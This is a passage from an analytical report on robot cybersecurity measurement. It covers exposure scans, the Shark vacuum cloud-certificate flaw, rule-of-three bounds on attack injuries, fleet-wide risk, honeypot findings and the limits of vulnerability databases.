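Neither team's main scans covered ROS 2. Mayoral-Vilches reported in 2021 that a month of scanning for DDS, the communication standard that ROS 2 uses, found more than 600 publicly reachable services in 34 countries. Other industries also use DDS, so some of these services may not be robots.

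A system that shows up in a scan may still be well protected. *aztarna, a footprinting tool for robots* (Mayoral Vilches, Olalde Mendia and colleagues, 2018) describes a free scanner that can recognise a secured version of ROS from its digital certificates. These certificates list what each program may do, so an outsider can learn this about the robot without being able to connect to it.

Industrial control systems have had far more scanning than robots, and the results show how much the method matters:

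- **Decoys inflate the count.** *All that Glitters is not Gold* found about 150,000 exposed industrial systems, but 15% to 25% of them appeared to be honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.
- **Unusual ports reduce it.** Durumeric et al. (2025) estimate that the scanning service Censys sees 98% of services on the ten most popular ports but only 62% across all ports.
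- **The wording of a search can change everything.** Flare's *427 or 4 Devices?* compared two reasonable searches for the same kind of industrial equipment in the UK. One returned 427 devices and the other four, because a device can use the right protocol without revealing what it is.

Surveys can give a very different impression of how many robots are exposed to the internet than public searches do. DeMarinis and colleagues describe earlier research on industrial robots in which 30% of the experts surveyed had robots accessible from the internet. The same research found only 28 robots through public search engines, along with thousands of industrial routers that might have had robots behind them.

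Routers are probably the biggest limitation of these scans. A robot behind an ordinary home or office router is invisible to them unless someone has set the router to accept outside connections. Most robot vacuums connect to their maker's cloud service, so a scan of the whole internet would miss them, even if a flaw in that service exposed all of them.

### One vacuum flaw and 1.5 million serial numbers

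A scan can miss a lot, as the Shark vacuum flaw described earlier shows. According to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026), tokay0 took apart a Shark RV2320EDUS and found that its certificate for Amazon's cloud worked for any Shark device in the same region.

The cloud service for a Shark robot vacuum correctly checked which vacuum was connecting, but did not properly limit what that vacuum could do. Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State calls this a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure" in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026).

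Coverage of the flaw includes at least four different numbers of vacuums:

| Number | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1 | Other vacuums that tokay0 controlled, using two he had bought |
| 673,816 | Vacuums that sent a reply linked to the command feature |
| 1,517,605 | Serial numbers he saw in one region in 24 hours |
| "Millions" | Vacuums that may have been vulnerable, according to CyberInsider |

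The exact counts come from James (2026), *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. About 44% of the vacuums sent the reply, which tokay0 took as a sign that they supported the command feature. He did not test each one, so some might have rejected a command. The true number could also be higher, because he watched only one region and would have missed any vacuum that was offline that day.

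News reports differ on how the researcher got the replies. Rogerson describes the vacuums as responding to a "command probe", which suggests that the researcher sent them something. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) says that he only observed them communicating with the cloud. The difference affects how to classify the event, because sending messages to strangers' vacuums is closer to a security incident than watching their traffic.

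The flaw could have given an attacker live video, maps of homes and Wi-Fi passwords on models that had those features. Vacuum Wars found no public evidence that anyone used it against customers. SharkNinja acknowledged the report in March, and tokay0 published his findings on 13 July, before the flaw was fixed. The company fixed it in the cloud a week later and then said it had "completely addressed" the problem.

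On the most cautious reading, tokay0 demonstrated control of one vacuum. If the replies reliably indicate how many vacuums the flaw exposed, that number is about 12,000 times the average of 57 cleaning robots that the Irvine team found by scanning the entire internet.

A vulnerability database would have at most one record for this flaw. According to CyberInsider, tokay0 asked MITRE for a CVE number after the usual 90-day disclosure period had passed, but the flaw had no number when he published.

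A vulnerability record doesn't show how many robots a flaw affects. For example, GCVE's *CVE-2024-11147*, on a flaw in Ecovacs robots, gives the affected product only as "Unspecified robots" and lists every version as affected.

### An upper limit on attack injuries

There seems to be no public record of an attack on an industrial robot injuring anyone. Researchers can use this to calculate how high the risk could be, but not to conclude that it is zero.

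Suppose each robot has the same small chance p of being involved in an attack injury in a year. The chance of no injuries in n robot-years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

- e^(−pn) = 0.05
- pn = 3.0
- p = 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It assumes that every attack injury is recorded. If people recognise and report only a share d of them, the expected number of recorded injuries falls from pn to pnd, and the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × d).

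The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the number of industrial robots in use in 2025 at a record 5 million. That many robots accumulate about 5 million robot-years of use in one year.

| Share of attack injuries recognised and reported (d) | Upper limit per million robots per year | Upper limit worldwide per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 3 |
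| 0.1 | 6 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 60 | 300 |

These are upper limits, not forecasts, and the true number could be zero in every row. The worldwide limit is 3 ÷ d, because the number of robots cancels out when the rate is multiplied by the installed base. Better sales figures would therefore make the rate per robot more accurate but would not change the limit on total injuries, which depends only on the share of attack injuries that people recognise and report.

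Nobody has measured d. If engineers checked for an attack after 20% of injuries caused by attacks, always recognised one when they checked, and made half of those cases public, d would be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Since so few people seem to check robots' logs, values well below 0.1 are plausible. China installs more industrial robots than any other country, according to The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026), and incidents in Chinese factories could easily be missing from English-language databases, which could lower d further.

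Using more years would lower the limit. The number of robots grew by 9% in 2025, so there were about 4.6 million the year before. If 2024 was also free of attack injuries, combining the two years gives about 9.6 million robot-years and cuts the top row's rate from 0.6 to 0.3 per million. But this assumes the risk was the same in both years. Going back a decade would include many robots with fewer network connections, and years in which attackers had weaker tools.

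Accident records provide a second check, because an attack that nobody recognises may still injure a worker. A search of OSHA's severe injury reports found 77 robot accidents over eight years, so even if every one had been an attack, which is extremely unlikely, attacks would account for about ten severe injuries a year in those US records. The true limit is somewhat higher because the search missed some robot accidents, and this figure doesn't cover minor injuries or other countries. Still, hundreds of severe injuries a year from hidden attacks in the US look implausible.

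### When one attack reaches a whole fleet

The rule of three treats every robot-year as an independent trial, like a roll of a die. This is reasonable if attackers break into robots one at a time, but badly wrong if one break-in can reach thousands of robots.

Juraj Janosik of ESET argues in Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* that attackers are likely to target the systems around a robot, such as fleet management software, cloud services and update channels. One successful attack on these could affect many machines. ESET sells security products, but the Shark and DJI flaws support the argument.

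In another invented example, the 5 million robots belong to 50 fleets of 100,000, and each fleet depends on one cloud service. A year without a fleet-wide attack counts as 50 trials instead of 5 million, so the upper limit on the chance of an attack is 3 ÷ 50, or about 6% per fleet per year. If an attack made 1% of a fleet's robots injure one person each, it would cause 1,000 injuries.

| | Separate attacks | Fleet-wide attacks |
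|---|---|---|
| Independent trials in a year | 5,000,000 | 50 |
| Upper limit on harmful attacks a year | 3 | 3 |
| Injuries per harmful attack | 1 | 1,000 |
| Upper limit on average injuries a year | 3 | 3,000 |

The same clean record is therefore compatible with an average a thousand times higher. That average would describe any single year poorly, because most years would have no injuries and an occasional year would have a great many.

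Under-reporting matters much less for large attacks. One unexplained movement by a robot arm looks like a fault, but a thousand in one afternoon would attract attention, so d would probably be close to 1. The main uncertainty is then how often such attacks happen, and a few years without one provide little evidence about the frequency of rare events.

The fleet example is deliberately simple. Many factory robots don't depend on a shared cloud service, and independent emergency stops or speed limits could prevent a hijacked robot from hurting anyone. Dividing a fleet into separate parts also limits how many robots an attacker can reach. Malwarebytes explains that Amazon's cloud regions are isolated from one another, so a certificate from one Shark vacuum worked only within its own region. A single region still had more than 1.5 million serial numbers.

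### Are there few attacks, or do people miss them?

One explanation for the short list of attacks on robots is that attackers have little to gain. A criminal can demand a ransom for a company's files or sell stolen passwords, but it is harder to make money by taking control of a stranger's robot vacuum or robot arm.

In late 2023, Chen and colleagues set up 38 ROS honeypots around the world. The honeypots received more than 4,000 packets (small units of network traffic) from over 220 addresses, but none seemed to be a malicious attempt to find ROS. Some of the traffic was probably hostile, including an attempt to exploit Log4Shell, a well-known flaw in ordinary software. The packets aimed at ROS 2 came from the legitimate search engine Shodan and a Danish university. Brown University's *ROS Internet Mapping Project* also reported that its team had seen no attacks on ROS.

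Industrial equipment seems to attract far more interest than robots do. Censys' *Who's Knocking on Your PLC?* describes a honeypot that imitated industrial systems and recorded 764 events from 188 addresses in nine days in late 2025. That is about 85 events a day, while the average ROS honeypot received 2.8 packets a day. The two rates are not directly comparable, because events and packets are different units and the data were collected two years apart. Many of the industrial events may also have been harmless scans.

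The 38 ROS honeypots are weaker evidence than 38 independent observations would be, since someone scanning the whole internet would probably have reached most of them. They also ran a tutorial program in which one part sends another a short text message every second, so an attacker looking for a robot to steer would have found nothing of interest. Judging by the packet counts, they probably recorded for five or six weeks. By the rule of three, seeing no malicious scans in that time is still compatible with a rate of about one every two weeks.

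The other explanation is that attacks happen but nobody notices or reports them. The Ecovacs attackers shouted at people through the vacuums' speakers, so the victims noticed. If the attackers had watched silently through the cameras, the owners might never have known. The attacks on record are therefore probably the ones that were easy to notice.

Even an outsider who noticed a security problem might be unable to warn the owner. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) found that about 70% of roughly 134,000 exposed industrial systems were on consumer and mobile networks, where registration details often identify the telecoms company rather than whoever runs the equipment. Exposed robots on such networks would be just as hard to trace.

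Several kinds of evidence could help decide between the explanations:

| Evidence | Would suggest few attacks | Would suggest missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys that behave like real robots | They stay quiet for a year or more | Strangers soon try to move them or use their cameras |
| Logs from a random sample of robots in use | Owners can account for all the commands | Some robots obeyed commands from strangers |
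| Cloud logs from before a flaw was fixed | Only researchers used the flaw | Someone else used it earlier |
| Criminal markets | Nobody sells access to robots | Sellers offer logins or private video |

The cloud logs could be the quickest to check. If SharkNinja still has complete records from before 20 July, the company should be able to see whether any certificate besides tokay0's was used to send commands to other people's vacuums. If none was, that would be strong evidence that nobody else had exploited that flaw, though not evidence about other makers' products.

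Checking the logs of randomly chosen robots would be more widely useful. If investigators checked 1,000 vacuums and found no intrusions, they could use the rule of three to estimate that fewer than 0.3% had a detectable intrusion. This would reassure an individual owner, but 0.3% of 1.5 million vacuums is still 4,500. The checks would also miss intrusions if attackers had erased the logs.

Both explanations are probably partly right, depending on the kind of harm. Serious injuries caused by attacks are probably rare, because injuries tend to leave records even when nobody finds the cause, and those records contain few robot cases. Secret spying through household robots is much harder to rule out, because it injures nobody and few owners could detect it. Both conclusions may stop holding, because attackers' interest could grow quickly if someone found an easy way to make money from attacking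 robots.

### What the databases are good for

Public databases are most useful for finding known flaws in a product. A hospital can look up its robot, learn which software versions are vulnerable and check whether there is a fix. It should search for the maker, the model and any shared components, since records are often incomplete. An empty result means only that nobody has published a flaw under those names.

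The records can also help compare how quickly makers respond, if the flaws are similar and the time is measured from the same event. SharkNinja took about four months from the first report to fix its cloud permissions, and Unitree took about two months to fix a similar mistake in the G1's cloud service. One case each is not enough to judge either company in general, but a buyer could reasonably ask SharkNinja why the fix came only after publication.

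It also makes sense to look for common causes. The Shark, DJI and G1 flaws all involved over-broad cloud permissions, so other robot makers have good reason to check their own. Even a few well-documented cases can reveal such a mistake without a complete count of flaws.

The data do not support ranking makers' safety by their number of records. SharkNinja has at most one record for its cloud flaw, while Unitree has at least 11 records. SharkNinja could therefore look far safer, even though its flaw may have exposed hundreds of thousands of homes.

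Forecasting injuries from vulnerability records is even less reliable, because the records don't show how many robots an attacker could reach or how likely an attack is. The limits calculated above range from three to 3,000 injuries a year, depending on assumptions that can't be checked against any public database.

A lack of database entries for a type of robot also doesn't prove that it is safe, as Alias Robotics' tests of an exoskeleton and a window cleaner showed.
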